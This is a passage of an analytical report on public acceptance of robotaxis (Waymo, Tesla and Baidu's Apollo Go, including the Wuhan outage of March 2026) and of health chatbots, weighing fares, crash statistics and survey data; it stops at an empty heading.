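|---|---|---|---|
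| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 | $23.20 |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 | $18.30 |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 | $17.30 |
| Tesla | not included | $8.17 | $11.50 |

Some of these changes may be due to differences in the trips studied. The winter study covered a wider area than the first, and in spring 2026 Uber and Lyft had a disproportionate share of the longer rides, which raised their average fares even as their price per mile fell.

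Waymo's premium is also smaller than it appears in Obi's price offers, which leave out the tips passengers give human drivers after the ride. In the winter figures, Waymo cost $2.22 more than Uber, a gap that a 13 per cent tip would close. Not tipping was the most popular advantage of driverless taxis in YouGov's national survey, so some customers probably consider tips when they compare prices. Tips do not account for all of the premium, because few passengers give the 31 per cent that would have closed the gap in spring 2025.

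Axios judged that Tesla was probably subsidising its low fares, since it was still paying monitors, though its cars carry fewer sensors than Waymo's and may be cheaper to run. Tesla had about 156 cars in the area and Waymo roughly 1,000. Tesla showed no sign of raising fares when demand rose, so its customers had to queue in busy periods. A 16-minute wait could therefore mean that many people wanted the cheap ride or that few cars were nearby.

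Waymo's large number of weekly rides doesn't show which service people prefer, because it depends on how many cars the company had as well as on how many people wanted a ride. In September 2026, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox began competing in San Francisco by offering free rides, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026).

### What Obi's survey adds

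Along with the winter fares, Obi published a survey of 2,002 consumers in states where at least one company offered autonomous rides. Sixty-three per cent said they were comfortable with autonomous vehicles, up from 35 per cent in Obi's spring 2025 study. Nearly half said such cars could become their main ride-hailing option, up from 24 per cent.

A rise of 28 points in less than a year would be remarkable, but a change in who answered could account for much of it. Robotaxis had reached more states between Obi's two surveys, so the second sample may have come from different places, and Obi's announcement gives no sample size for the first. In Pew's national survey a few weeks later, only 23 per cent of adults were at least somewhat comfortable with riding in a driverless car. Obi's chief executive said the survey matched demand among the company's own users, but people who install an app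 to compare rides are likely to be interested in a new kind of ride.

Safety was still the respondents' greatest concern, ahead of technical failures and data privacy, but many evidently expect to ride despite that worry. Their answers also depended on what was at stake. Fifty-seven per cent of men and 47 per cent of women would trust a robotaxi to pick up a child, while 62 per cent of men and 56 per cent of women would trust one to reach a hospital in an emergency.

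### How safe Waymo's cars are

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, 82.4 million of them in the Bay Area. Waymo estimates on its safety page that human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities would have had about 58 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Waymo's cars had three, or 95 per cent fewer. By the same comparison, they had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone.

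Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police records. It counts only crashes of passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways, and divides by the miles people drove there. It then gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, because a city-wide average would make human drivers look too safe by comparison if those streets were the most dangerous ones. For injury crashes, it also adds those never reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32 per cent of the total.

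The last step raises the human rate by nearly half, so critics might question it. Without it, the benchmark for injury crashes would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 per cent lower. Waymo did not make this correction to the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so human drivers may look slightly safer on those measures than they are.

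An independent comparison by IIHS, which used federal reports from 2021 to 2024, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. They had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction was much smaller in San Francisco (35 per cent) than in Phoenix (76 per cent) or Los Angeles (71 per cent). In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers.

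For San Francisco, the institute's 35 per cent is far below Waymo's claim of 90 per cent fewer injury crashes, but the two figures measure different things. IIHS included crashes that hurt nobody, such as minor rear-end collisions that a careful car can't always prevent. It also compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, whereas Waymo adjusts for the streets its cars use most. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the low figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. A Bay Area rider can be fairly confident that Waymo is safer than an average driver, but much less confident about how much safer.

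Other objections concern the comparison with human drivers. Waymo's cars often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure in a crash, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out. That can't explain the whole difference, because Waymo's cars also had 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle and 93 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians, and neither figure depends much on whether the cars carry passengers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) noted that the average human driver includes drunk, tired and distracted ones. A sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. But a customer who orders an Uber doesn't know how tired her driver is, so the average is a fairly reasonable comparison for her.

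Deaths are still too rare to compare. At the national rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have driven, so a difference of one or two could easily be chance. In February 2026 the transport researcher David Zipper, quoted in Fortune (2026), thought it was too early to say whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. The institute's July study has since weakened that view considerably for crashes and injuries, at least for Waymo on city streets.

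### School buses, a child and roadworks

A good average safety record can hide a repeated failure. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin had counted about twenty such cases in a single school year, some of them after Waymo had changed the software to prevent them. This kind of recall is a software update that doesn't require taking the cars to a garage.

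In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. Waymo said that, according to its model, a human driver would have reacted more slowly and hit the child at about twice the speed, Electrek reported. That may be right, but Waymo built the model and chose the human driver used for comparison. By July Waymo had recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis because cars had driven into freeway construction zones, according to TechSpot. Neither Waymo's benchmark nor the institute's study covers freeways, so the published safety record gave no information about this fault.

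These incidents are consistent with the crash figures, because twenty illegal passes without a collision don't raise a crash rate. Parents still have good reason to object to a car that mostly drives well but ignores one rule that protects children. The people at risk were also mostly outside the car, so a passenger could know about every incident and still correctly decide that her own ride was safe.

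A single event can matter more to a company's survival than its crash rate. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), who carried out the institute's study, note that a single crash was enough to end each of two earlier programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Waymo's cars, by contrast, went on to drive more, averaging 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter of 2026. Riders may have judged that Waymo's overall record was still good, or they may not have followed the news.

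### Tesla's first fourteen crashes

While Tesla was charging $8.17 in the Bay Area, most of the public evidence about its robotaxis came from Austin, where the service opened in June 2025 with about a dozen cars. Human monitors rode in those cars too, but usually in the passenger seat. By February 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes to the federal government, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026).

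A crash rate also needs a number of miles, and Tesla had not published one for the period. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) used an estimate of 800,000, which Fred Lambert of the news site Electrek had extrapolated from Tesla's earnings figures:

800,000 ÷ 14 ≈ 57,000 miles per crash

A count as small as 14 would vary by luck even if the cars drove exactly the same way. The usual 95 per cent range for 14 crashes is about 7.7 to 23.5, or between one crash per 105,000 miles and one per 34,000.

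EVXL compared Tesla's rate of one crash every 57,000 miles with three figures for human drivers. American drivers have one police-recorded crash about every 500,000 miles, which would make Tesla's rate about nine times worse. If unreported bumps are included, the human figure is closer to one every 200,000 miles, which would make Tesla's rate 3.5 times worse. Tesla's own safety report gives a human figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles, which would make Tesla's rate four times worse.

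The spread comes mainly from what counts as a crash, because companies report many minor collisions that human drivers don't. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read descriptions of 736 reported crashes of automated cars and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of them to the police. If that share applied to Tesla, about three of its 14 crashes would count, or 3.9 per million miles. That would make Tesla about as safe as human drivers on city streets, whose rate the institute puts at 4.06.

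But the 22 per cent probably doesn't apply. On 16 June 2025, days before Tesla opened in Austin, the government raised the threshold for reporting, bringing it closer to what the police record, so a larger share of Tesla's reports should be serious. If all 14 were, the rate would be 17.5 per million miles, about 4.3 times the human rate. Tesla's true rate is therefore somewhere between one and four times the human rate, or between about half and seven times after allowing for chance.

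A researcher could have narrowed this range by reading the crash descriptions, as the institute did for other companies, but Tesla withheld them. Electrek complained of a "complete lack of transparency" about the causes, and contrasted it with the detail Waymo publishes. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla also revised its report of a July 2025 crash, in which a car turning right hit an SUV at two miles an hour. Tesla first listed the crash as "property damage only", and later disclosed that someone had gone to hospital.

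Another reason for caution is that the monitors were there to prevent crashes. The count therefore reflects the software and a human together, and could make the software look better than it was. The count is also an uncertain guide to the Bay Area, where the monitor is the driver and can take over more easily.

### Rides without a monitor

Tesla began removing safety monitors from its cars in Austin on 22 January 2026. In July the company's AI chief told investors that the cars had covered more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The federal files contain three driverless crashes in May and three in June, which Tesla evidently did not consider notable.

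Those counts come from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter that is hostile to Tesla but counts the company's own reports. It found 24 driverless crashes over nearly two million miles by the end of September, 15 of them in August and September. That is about one every 83,000 miles, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 56,000 to 130,000. The early estimate of 57,000 falls inside that range, so there is no clear sign that the cars did better or worse after the monitors left.

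Tesla's record looks better on injuries. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash that sent someone to hospital. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, so they would have had about six over the same distance. The comparison rests on very few injury crashes and depends on Tesla's reports being complete, but it suggests that most of the 24 crashes were minor.

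The crash descriptions had become public by then, and they showed that a remote operator was driving the car in five crashes, three of them since January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself before the operator took control. Tesla reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five, and in two reports it did not mark a remote operator in the field for that purpose. Motorhead found no case of remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. A rider who assumed that software alone was driving her Tesla could not have learned otherwise while the descriptions were secret.

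In October 2026 Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report. According to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news item, the company claimed 4.99 million driverless kilometres (3.1 million miles) with no injuries and no airbag deployments. It estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over that distance. The claim of no injuries conflicts with the hospital case in the federal files. Tesla may have defined injuries in a way that excluded that crash, but a customer who read only the company's report would not know about it.

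Tesla's reports now come weekly, faster than those of Waymo, which publishes about three months after each quarter ends (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Tesla's best week by the time of that article, 558,000 driverless miles, was a seventh of Waymo's weekly average in the spring. In December Tesla announced ten million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, found it unclear whether the total included supervised driving. If it did, it can't be used to work out how often the cars crash without a monitor.

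Tesla has also introduced the Cybercab, a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that Cybercabs crashed eight times in their first two months of service. Without the number of miles they drove, it is unclear whether this is a high crash rate.

### How much risk the discount covers

The acceptance rule from the first section can be used to judge the Tesla fare. The benefit is the saving on the fare minus the value of the extra time spent waiting.

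Tesla was cheapest in winter, when the public knew least. It charged an average of $1.99 per kilometre, so an $8.17 ride covered about 4.1 kilometres, or two and a half miles. The ride cost $7.30 less than with Lyft, but the wait was about 12 minutes longer. If the rider values her time at $20 an hour, the extra wait costs her $4 and reduces her saving to $3.30.

Tesla's customers may take shorter trips than Waymo's, but that doesn't fully explain Tesla's lower average fare, because Tesla also charges less per kilometre. Obi put its price per kilometre at less than half of its rivals', and Axios put it at about a third. At those ratios, a rival would charge between $16 and $24 for the same 4.1 kilometres.

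The earlier calculation counted only deaths, at 16 cents a mile. On city streets injuries matter much more. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 0.39 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, and 6.71 with any injury. Suppose that the rider values avoiding a serious injury at a twentieth of a death, or $710,000, and avoiding a lesser one at $100,000. These two values are assumptions for the sake of the example. The ordinary risk of a mile is then:

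deaths: 1.10 ÷ 100,000,000 × $14,200,000 = $0.16

serious injuries: 0.39 ÷ 1,000,000 × $710,000 = $0.28

other injuries: 6.32 ÷ 1,000,000 × $100,000 = $0.63

The total is $1.07 a mile, or $2.68 for the trip, nearly seven times the cost of deaths alone. If half of the harm falls on other people, the rider's own share is $1.34. Her $3.30 would cover about 2.5 times that amount in added harm, so she should refuse the Tesla if it is more than about 3.5 times as dangerous as an ordinary car.

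The same calculation applies to the other two services, with a small change for Waymo. Its injury rate in San Francisco is about a tenth of the ordinary rate, so a rider who chooses Tesla over Waymo also gives up that safety advantage.

| Instead of | Tesla saves | After a $4 wait | Refuse above this multiple of ordinary risk, counting her own risk | The same, counting everyone's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
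| Lyft | $7.30 | $3.30 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Uber | $9.30 | $5.30 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Waymo | $11.52 | $7.52 | 5.7 | 2.9 |

Crash reports from Austin put Tesla's risk between one and four times the ordinary risk, before allowing for chance. A well-informed rider who considered only her own safety would therefore usually have been right to take the Tesla, even over a Waymo with a far better record. She should have refused it only if the alternative was Lyft and Tesla's risk was near the top of that range. The choice between Tesla and Lyft was less clear for a rider who also considered people outside the car, because the highest risk at which she should still have chosen Tesla falls to 2.2 times the ordinary risk, in the middle of the range.

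These limits depend on the assumptions. Halving both injury values raises the limit against Lyft from 3.5 to a little over five. Someone who would pay $40 an hour to avoid waiting on a street corner should prefer Lyft even if the Tesla is equally safe. A longer trip saves more money for the same wait, so the limit against Lyft rises to about five for a five-mile trip, while on a one-mile trip the saving is worth less than the wait. With the estimated fares for spring 2026, and assuming unchanged waits, the limit against Lyft falls from 3.5 to about 2.4.

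### Which explanation fits each service

Waymo's customers could nearly always have taken a cheaper car. This counts against the idea that people accept robotaxis because of a discount, though not against the wider idea that they accept them for side benefits. CleanTechnica attributed the demand largely to the peace and quiet of a car with no driver, and Axios, summarising Obi's study, mentioned novelty. Safety may also have contributed. By the calculation above, removing nine tenths of the ordinary risk over two and a half miles is worth about $1.20 to a well-informed rider, which is roughly half of Waymo's winter premium over Uber and under a third of its premium over Lyft. Safety alone would not have persuaded her to pay the difference, unless she cared about it much more than the average person or counted the benefit to others.

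Waymo's customers can therefore make an informed trade, because the figures are public and independent researchers have checked the main claim. A customer who knew the figures would find the ride a reasonable purchase. It is doubtful that many do, given how few Americans think driverless cars are the safer choice. Some probably judge the ride safe because the cabin is quiet and pleasant, a mistake that does them little harm while the cars remain safer than average drivers.

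Tesla's Bay Area riders in the winter of 2025–26 are better described as taking an unexamined risk than as making an informed trade. A careful customer could not have found the crash descriptions or an official count of miles, and any crash rate she worked out from press estimates would have been uncertain by a factor of more than ten. She may have reasoned, sensibly, that a person in the driver's seat would prevent the worst, but that was a guess about the monitor, not a judgment of Tesla's record. Her choice was probably worth the money, but it was not an informed one. Since October 2026, riders in Texas have had much more information, so they can make an informed trade if they look beyond the company's own report.

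Resignation doesn't explain why people use either service, because anyone in San Francisco who disliked the terms could switch to one of three other companies within minutes, two of which use human drivers.

In Obi's data, Tesla's average fare in San Francisco in spring 2026 varied from day to day between about $8 and more than $14, while the cars and their monitors stayed the same. Researchers could survey Obi's users on both cheap and expensive days about how safe they think a Tesla is. This would come close to the fare experiment described in the first section.

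## Cheap driverless rides in Wuhan and the outage of March 2026

In Wuhan, a city of 14 million people in central China, Apollo Go, a service of the internet company Baidu, offered rides that were both cheap and driverless. Waymo's customers paid extra for a car with no driver, and Tesla's cheap rides in the Bay Area still had a person at the wheel.

### Fares and drivers in 2024

By the summer of 2024 Baidu had more than 500 robotaxis in Wuhan and planned to add 1,000 by the end of the year. Fortune's *China’s gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024) reports that one 30-minute daytime trip of almost ten kilometres cost about 14 yuan ($1.93) after a company discount of almost 26 yuan. The discounted fare was roughly a third of the price of a comparable premium ride with Didi, China's main ride-hailing company.

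Without the discount, the trip would have cost about 40 yuan, compared with an implied 42 yuan or so for the premium Didi. Nearly all of the price advantage therefore came from Baidu's subsidy. An ordinary Didi costs less than a premium one, so the robotaxi might well have cost more than an ordinary Didi at full price. Analysts at JPMorgan Chase described the service's finances as "discouragingly deep loss-making". FintecDaily, a Chinese financial news site, reported in September 2026 that each car in Wuhan made a profit, with a peak of 20 rides a day, so Baidu's costs or discounts must have changed by then.

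One passenger in the Fortune article, 43-year-old insurance worker Eric Hu, tried a robotaxi on a work trip and said it went well. He said he would ride regularly if fares stayed low, but he also thought governments should worry if all taxi drivers lost their jobs. Other residents complained that the cars held up traffic and nicknamed them "silly radishes", a pun on the service's Chinese name. Feng Zhengming, a Didi driver, thought a robot was less flexible than a person. Some drivers said they weren't worried while the fleet was so small.

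Taxi companies were more worried. The city had an estimated 24,000 taxi drivers, and one company called for tighter limits on where the robotaxis could go, saying the technology "makes the lower class hungry". According to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), Wuhan residents protested because they feared that taxi drivers would lose their work. Regulators froze new approvals in late 2024 to calm the protesters, then resumed approvals in early 2025.

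The protests were about jobs, so neither lower fares nor a better crash record would have addressed the protesters' complaint. They also show how much acceptance and public support can differ within one city, since Baidu was filling its cars while the authorities were trying to quiet public anger about them.

Apollo Go kept growing after the outage. China Daily reported that it gave 2.2 million fully driverless rides across all its cities in the second quarter of 2025, and Baidu reported 3.4 million in the fourth. The total fell to 3.2 million in the first quarter of 2026, but Baidu (2026) said weekly rides peaked above 350,000 in March.

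### The evening of 31 March

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, Wuhan police began receiving reports of Apollo Go cars blocking the roads (Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026)). The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who put the number of cars at 100 or more. The police reported no injuries and suspected a system failure.

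The consequences for passengers depended on where their cars had stopped. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that Lu Guanggu's car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The doors would open, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. Nobody answered his calls to customer service, and a trip that normally took 20 minutes lasted nearly two hours. Apollo Go offered him a free ride, another free trip and two 20-yuan vouchers, which he thought inadequate. Online videos showed that other drivers had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

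The Chinese news site ifeng reported that one passenger pressed the emergency button several times, but the system hung up, and that the passenger called customer service more than 20 times before getting through. FintecDaily repeated the account of another passenger, who reached someone on the emergency line within seconds, opened the door and walked away.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the link between the cars and Baidu's central systems had probably broken, and that the driving software was a less likely cause. An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily gave a more favourable explanation, that the cars had detected something abnormal and stopped as a precaution. Both accounts could be true. Stopping is often the safest thing a car can do when it detects a problem, but a car stopped in a live lane of a ring road is itself a hazard, and Zhu said that it should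 ideally pull over to the roadside first. By September, Baidu still had not published the cause.

### The licence suspension

In late April, The Star carried a Bloomberg report that China had stopped issuing new licences for vehicles that drive without human intervention, and that companies could not add cars, start new tests or enter new cities. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Existing services elsewhere continued, but Baidu's operations in Wuhan stopped entirely.

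The suspension is no longer in force. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), another Bloomberg report with unnamed sources, says that officials finished an industry-wide safety review in late June and that permits were returning gradually, city by city. One of the first went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Wuhan residents began seeing Apollo Go cars on the streets again in early July, some with safety drivers. By August people could book them in three outlying districts, though FintecDaily reported long waits in one, Caidian, because no car accepted the order.

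In the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, Waymo's stalled cars had also blocked roads and hindered emergency vehicles. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the city's emergency management director, who complained that public safety staff had to move the cars. No federal regulation followed. The two cases suggest that one failure can stop many cars at once in both expensive and cheap services.

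### A hundred stalls, spread out or all at once

A passenger can tell whether her own car brakes smoothly, but not whether all the cars share a fault. Suppose two companies each run 1,000 robotaxis. In the first fleet, cars break down independently, and 100 stalls occur over the year. In the second, the only stalls happen one evening, when a shared fault stops 100 cars at once. At 20 rides per car per day, each fleet provides 7.3 million rides a year, so if every stalled car is carrying a passenger, the chance of a stall is one in 73,000 per ride with either company.

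The first fleet averages 0.274 stalls a day. When events occur independently at an average of m a day, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly k of them on one day:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

Multiplying by 365 gives the number of days to expect in a year.

| Stalls in one day | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 278 days | 364 days |
| One | 76 days | 0 days |
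| Two | 10 days | 0 days |
| Three or more | 1 day | 1 day, with 100 stalls |

Suppose that each company has ten rescue crews, and that a crew needs half an hour to reach and clear a car. In the first fleet, a crew is almost always free, so a stranded passenger waits half an hour. In the second fleet, each crew has ten cars to clear, so passengers wait two and three-quarter hours on average, and the last ones wait five. Other road users are also worse off with the second fleet, because two cars stalled side by side block a two-lane road, while a single stalled car leaves one lane open.

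The average also does not show how hard the shared fault is to detect in advance. The first fleet would go a month without a stall only about once in 4,000 months, so a regulator could soon measure its risk. If shared faults strike the second fleet at random, once a year on average, it will have no stalls in 92 per cent of months and more than a third of years. As with rare crashes, a passenger could not tell from smooth rides which fleet she was using. Shared faults also make statistics such as the range given earlier for Tesla's 14 crashes less reliable, because that range assumed that the crashes were independent.

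Whether this should change a passenger's mind depends on how much harm the shared fault does. Suppose the outage cost passengers and everyone else affected a total of 10 million yuan. Spread over 7.3 million rides, that is about 1.40 yuan a ride, far less than the 26-yuan discount on the trip in 2024, so a well-informed passenger could still sensibly take the ride.

But if a shared fault made the cars drive through red lights and killed ten people, the harm would come to about 980 million yuan, or 134 yuan a ride, at the American value of $14.2 million per death. That value is probably too high for China, but even a tenth of it would add 13 yuan a ride, almost the whole discounted fare. Passengers could not work this out in advance, because they would need to know how often such a fault occurs and how many cars it affects.

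Refusing to ride gives her little protection either, because she can still end up behind a stalled robotaxi when she drives her own car on the ring road. A regulator can protect everyone on the road by requiring robotaxis to have backup communication links or to pull over when they lose contact.

Wuhan had smaller failures before the March 2026 outage. According to FintecDaily, several Apollo Go cars stalled in July 2024 and caused a traffic jam, and a map fault interrupted the service that August. A careful passenger might have suspected from these incidents that the cars could fail together, but she could not have estimated how often. That risk therefore went unexamined, even if she judged the others well.

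### Whether passengers came back

Company-wide figures show a sharp fall after the outage and then a recovery, but they do not separate Wuhan from other cities. Baidu (2026) left the quarterly number of rides out of its second-quarter results, though it had reported one for the first quarter. Its total was more than 22 million rides by April and, according to Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026), more than 23 million in August. Both totals are rounded down, so the increase could be anything up to two million. At the first quarter's pace, Apollo Go would have added about 3.7 million rides between the end of April and the August results, so its actual pace was at most a little over half that.

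The distance figures extend later into the year. They come from Baidu (2025), its two later reports, and *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a news item on the third-quarter results. The monthly averages below are calculated from the rounded totals.

| Period | Distance added | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to May 2026 | about 90 million km | 15 million km |
| May to August 2026 | about 20 million km | 7 million km |
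| August to October 2026 | about 40 million km | 16 million km |

Because of rounding, the middle figure could be anywhere between 3 and 10 million, and the last between 12 and 20 million. The fall is still clear, and by autumn the fleet was probably driving about as much as before the outage. Distance is only a rough measure of use, though, because it includes test drives and trips without passengers.

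Baidu had taken its cars off the road in its largest Chinese market, so the fall doesn't show that passengers lost trust. The recovery is also weak evidence that people had stopped worrying, because some of it came from other cities, including Shenzhen, where driverless orders rose by about 170 per cent from one quarter to the next. In Caidian, passengers who wanted a ride could not get one, which suggests that a shortage of cars limited use there more than fear did.

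Wuhan residents posted about booking rides soon after the restart, so some people were willing to go back. FintecDaily's account of their return covers whether they could get a car but not what they paid. Eric Hu's remark about low fares is direct evidence of price as a motive, but he was one visitor, speaking almost two years before the outage.

### A survey of satisfied passengers

*Robotaxi on the Road* (2026), by Wang, Xie and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group, reports much more enthusiasm. The firm advises businesses and has long worked in the autonomous driving sector. The report names no client or outside funder, so readers cannot tell whether a robotaxi company helped pay for it.

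The survey's 462 respondents were a favourable group. Of these, 252 were early users, almost all of whom preferred driverless rides. The consultants had invited the other 210 to try the service, and 108 of them (51 per cent) then said they would prefer a driverless car if everything else were the same. Of those 108, 86 per cent gave privacy as a reason, 75 per cent the appeal of new technology, and 59 per cent safety and stability. Price wasn't among the listed reasons, and the question had asked them to assume that prices were the same, so the survey can't show how many people would stop using the service if fares rose.

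In Wuhan, 39 per cent of the new users preferred the driverless car, the lowest share of the four cities, and 25 per cent preferred a human driver. Low fares may have done more to attract passengers there than elsewhere, but chance could also explain the gap. If the 210 people were split evenly between the cities, the Wuhan figure is based on about 52 answers and has a margin of error of about 13 points.

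The consultants also took 79 test rides in four other cities, covering 786 kilometres, and suspected only three human takeovers. In a report published in April, just after the Wuhan outage, they concluded that the technology was ready for large-scale commercial use. The rides are reasonable evidence that individual cars drove well, but 79 rides would very probably miss a fault that affects a whole fleet once a year.

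### New terms for the same ride

On 18 August 2026, after the partial restart, Apollo Go updated the risk notice in its booking app. FintecDaily reports that the terms now describe the technology as still in testing and list network failures, lost communications, hacking and power cuts as known risks. Anyone who orders a ride accepts these terms. This is more warning than Lu Guanggu had, but passengers still can't learn from the terms what stopped the cars in March or how likely it is to happen again.

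The notice also covers only the person who books. A week later, Chinese lawmakers began to consider a draft traffic law that would penalise the manufacturer or importer for offences committed while automated driving is switched on. A company that blamed another cause would have to prove it. If blocking a lane counts as an offence, a fleet-wide stall could bring a hundred penalties at once. That would give the company an incentive to prevent stalls that passengers' choice of taxi does not provide.

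## Health chatbots and automated public decisions

Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache may never learn that the answer was wrong, because most headaches pass whatever the advice. By contrast, the passenger in Wuhan knew at once that her robotaxi had stopped. Surveys are more useful here than they were for robotaxis, because pollsters have asked the same people why they use chatbots and how much they trust them. People have less choice about automated decisions by public bodies, since someone who needs a visa can't apply to a rival office, so researchers can only ask which kind of system people would rather face.

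### Why people ask a chatbot

KFF (2026), an American health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults around the start of March and found that 32 per cent had asked a chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) describes a Gallup survey of 5,660 adults from late 2025, in which 25 per cent had ever used AI in this way. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that 34 per cent of adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons, based on a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. A second KFF poll (2026) found that the share of adults turning to AI for health information at least monthly rose from 17 per cent to 29 per cent in the two years to May.

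The table gives the reasons as shares of the people who use chatbots for health. The Pew column shows Pew's figures for all adults divided by the 34 per cent of adults who use them.

| Reason | KFF, major reason | West Health, any reason | Pew Research Center, any reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answers | 65% | 71% | 82% |
| Information at little or no cost | – | – | 65% |
| Did not want to pay for a doctor | – | 27% | – |
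| Could not afford a doctor | 19% | 14% | – |
| No doctor or appointment available | 18% | 16% | – |
| Privacy or embarrassment | 36% | 18% | 53% |

Speed ranks first in every column, but the answers about money depend on the wording. Nearly two thirds of Pew's users liked getting information for little or nothing, while only 14 to 19 per cent in the other surveys had turned to a chatbot because they couldn't afford a doctor. A free answer is a side benefit for people who could have paid for an appointment, but those who couldn't may have no other option, and their use is closer to resignation than acceptance.

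In KFF's figures, the shares of users who gave cost and lack of a doctor as major reasons add up to 37 per cent. Some users may have given both, so that second group is at most 37 per cent of users. At least 63 per cent gave neither reason, so for most users a chatbot is a convenience. Those without an alternative tend to be young or poor. In KFF's March poll, 38 per cent of users under 30 said that having no regular doctor or no appointment was a major reason, against 6 per cent of users aged 50 and over. In the Gallup survey, 32 per cent of users with incomes below $24,000 had been unable to pay for a visit, against 2 per cent of those on $180,000 or more.

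Poverty does not seem to make people more likely to ask a chatbot about health. Pew Research Center found that 48 per cent of upper-income adults used one for health, compared with 28 per cent of lower-income adults, though their reasons differed. Its *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust*, a survey of 5,111 adults in October 2025, found that uninsured people were more likely to use chatbots, even after allowing for age and income.

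People's health depends more on what they do after consulting a chatbot than on why they consulted it. In KFF's March poll, 58 per cent of those who had consulted AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or another provider. Among adults under 30, 36 per cent had consulted it, and more than half of those users (21 per cent of the age group) had not followed up. Some of them will have been well enough not to need a provider.

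West Health reports that 14 per cent of recent users, or 14 million adults, had skipped a visit in the past 30 days because of what AI told them. The total is hard to reconcile with its count of 66 million adults who had ever used AI for health advice, since 14 per cent of those is about nine million. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* records 2,407 answers to the question about skipped visits, 43 per cent of the whole sample. The survey may therefore have counted users in two different ways, and the percentage is safer to rely on than the total.

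### Answers that users doubt

Estimates of trust vary with the wording of the question even more than the reasons people give do. KFF found that 69 per cent of people who had asked AI about physical health trusted it at least a fair amount to give reliable health information. Only 18 per cent of non-users did, but the gap may be a selection effect, as with robotaxi riders. Among recent users in Gallup's survey, which offered a neutral answer, 33 per cent trusted the information, 33 per cent neither trusted nor distrusted it, and 34 per cent distrusted it. Only 4 per cent strongly trusted its accuracy. In Pew's October survey, 48 per cent of users called chatbot health information highly convenient and 18 per cent called it highly accurate, while 23 per cent thought it not very or not at all accurate.

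Between about a quarter and a third of users consult a source they doubt. In Gallup's report, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese infer that many Americans are making health decisions on information they don't fully trust. The percentages alone can't establish that, because all of the 14 per cent who skipped a visit could belong to the 33 per cent who trusted the answer. It can also be sensible to use a chatbot despite doubting it. Asking takes almost no time or money, and 59 per cent of recent users did their own research before seeing a doctor. Someone who doubts the chatbot and checks with her doctor may be trusting it about the right amount.

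People who trust a chatbot and don't check its answers with anyone run more risk. In KFF's May poll, 69 per cent of monthly users were confident they could tell true health information from false when it came from AI, compared with 51 per cent of people who used AI less often or never.

### What tests of accuracy found

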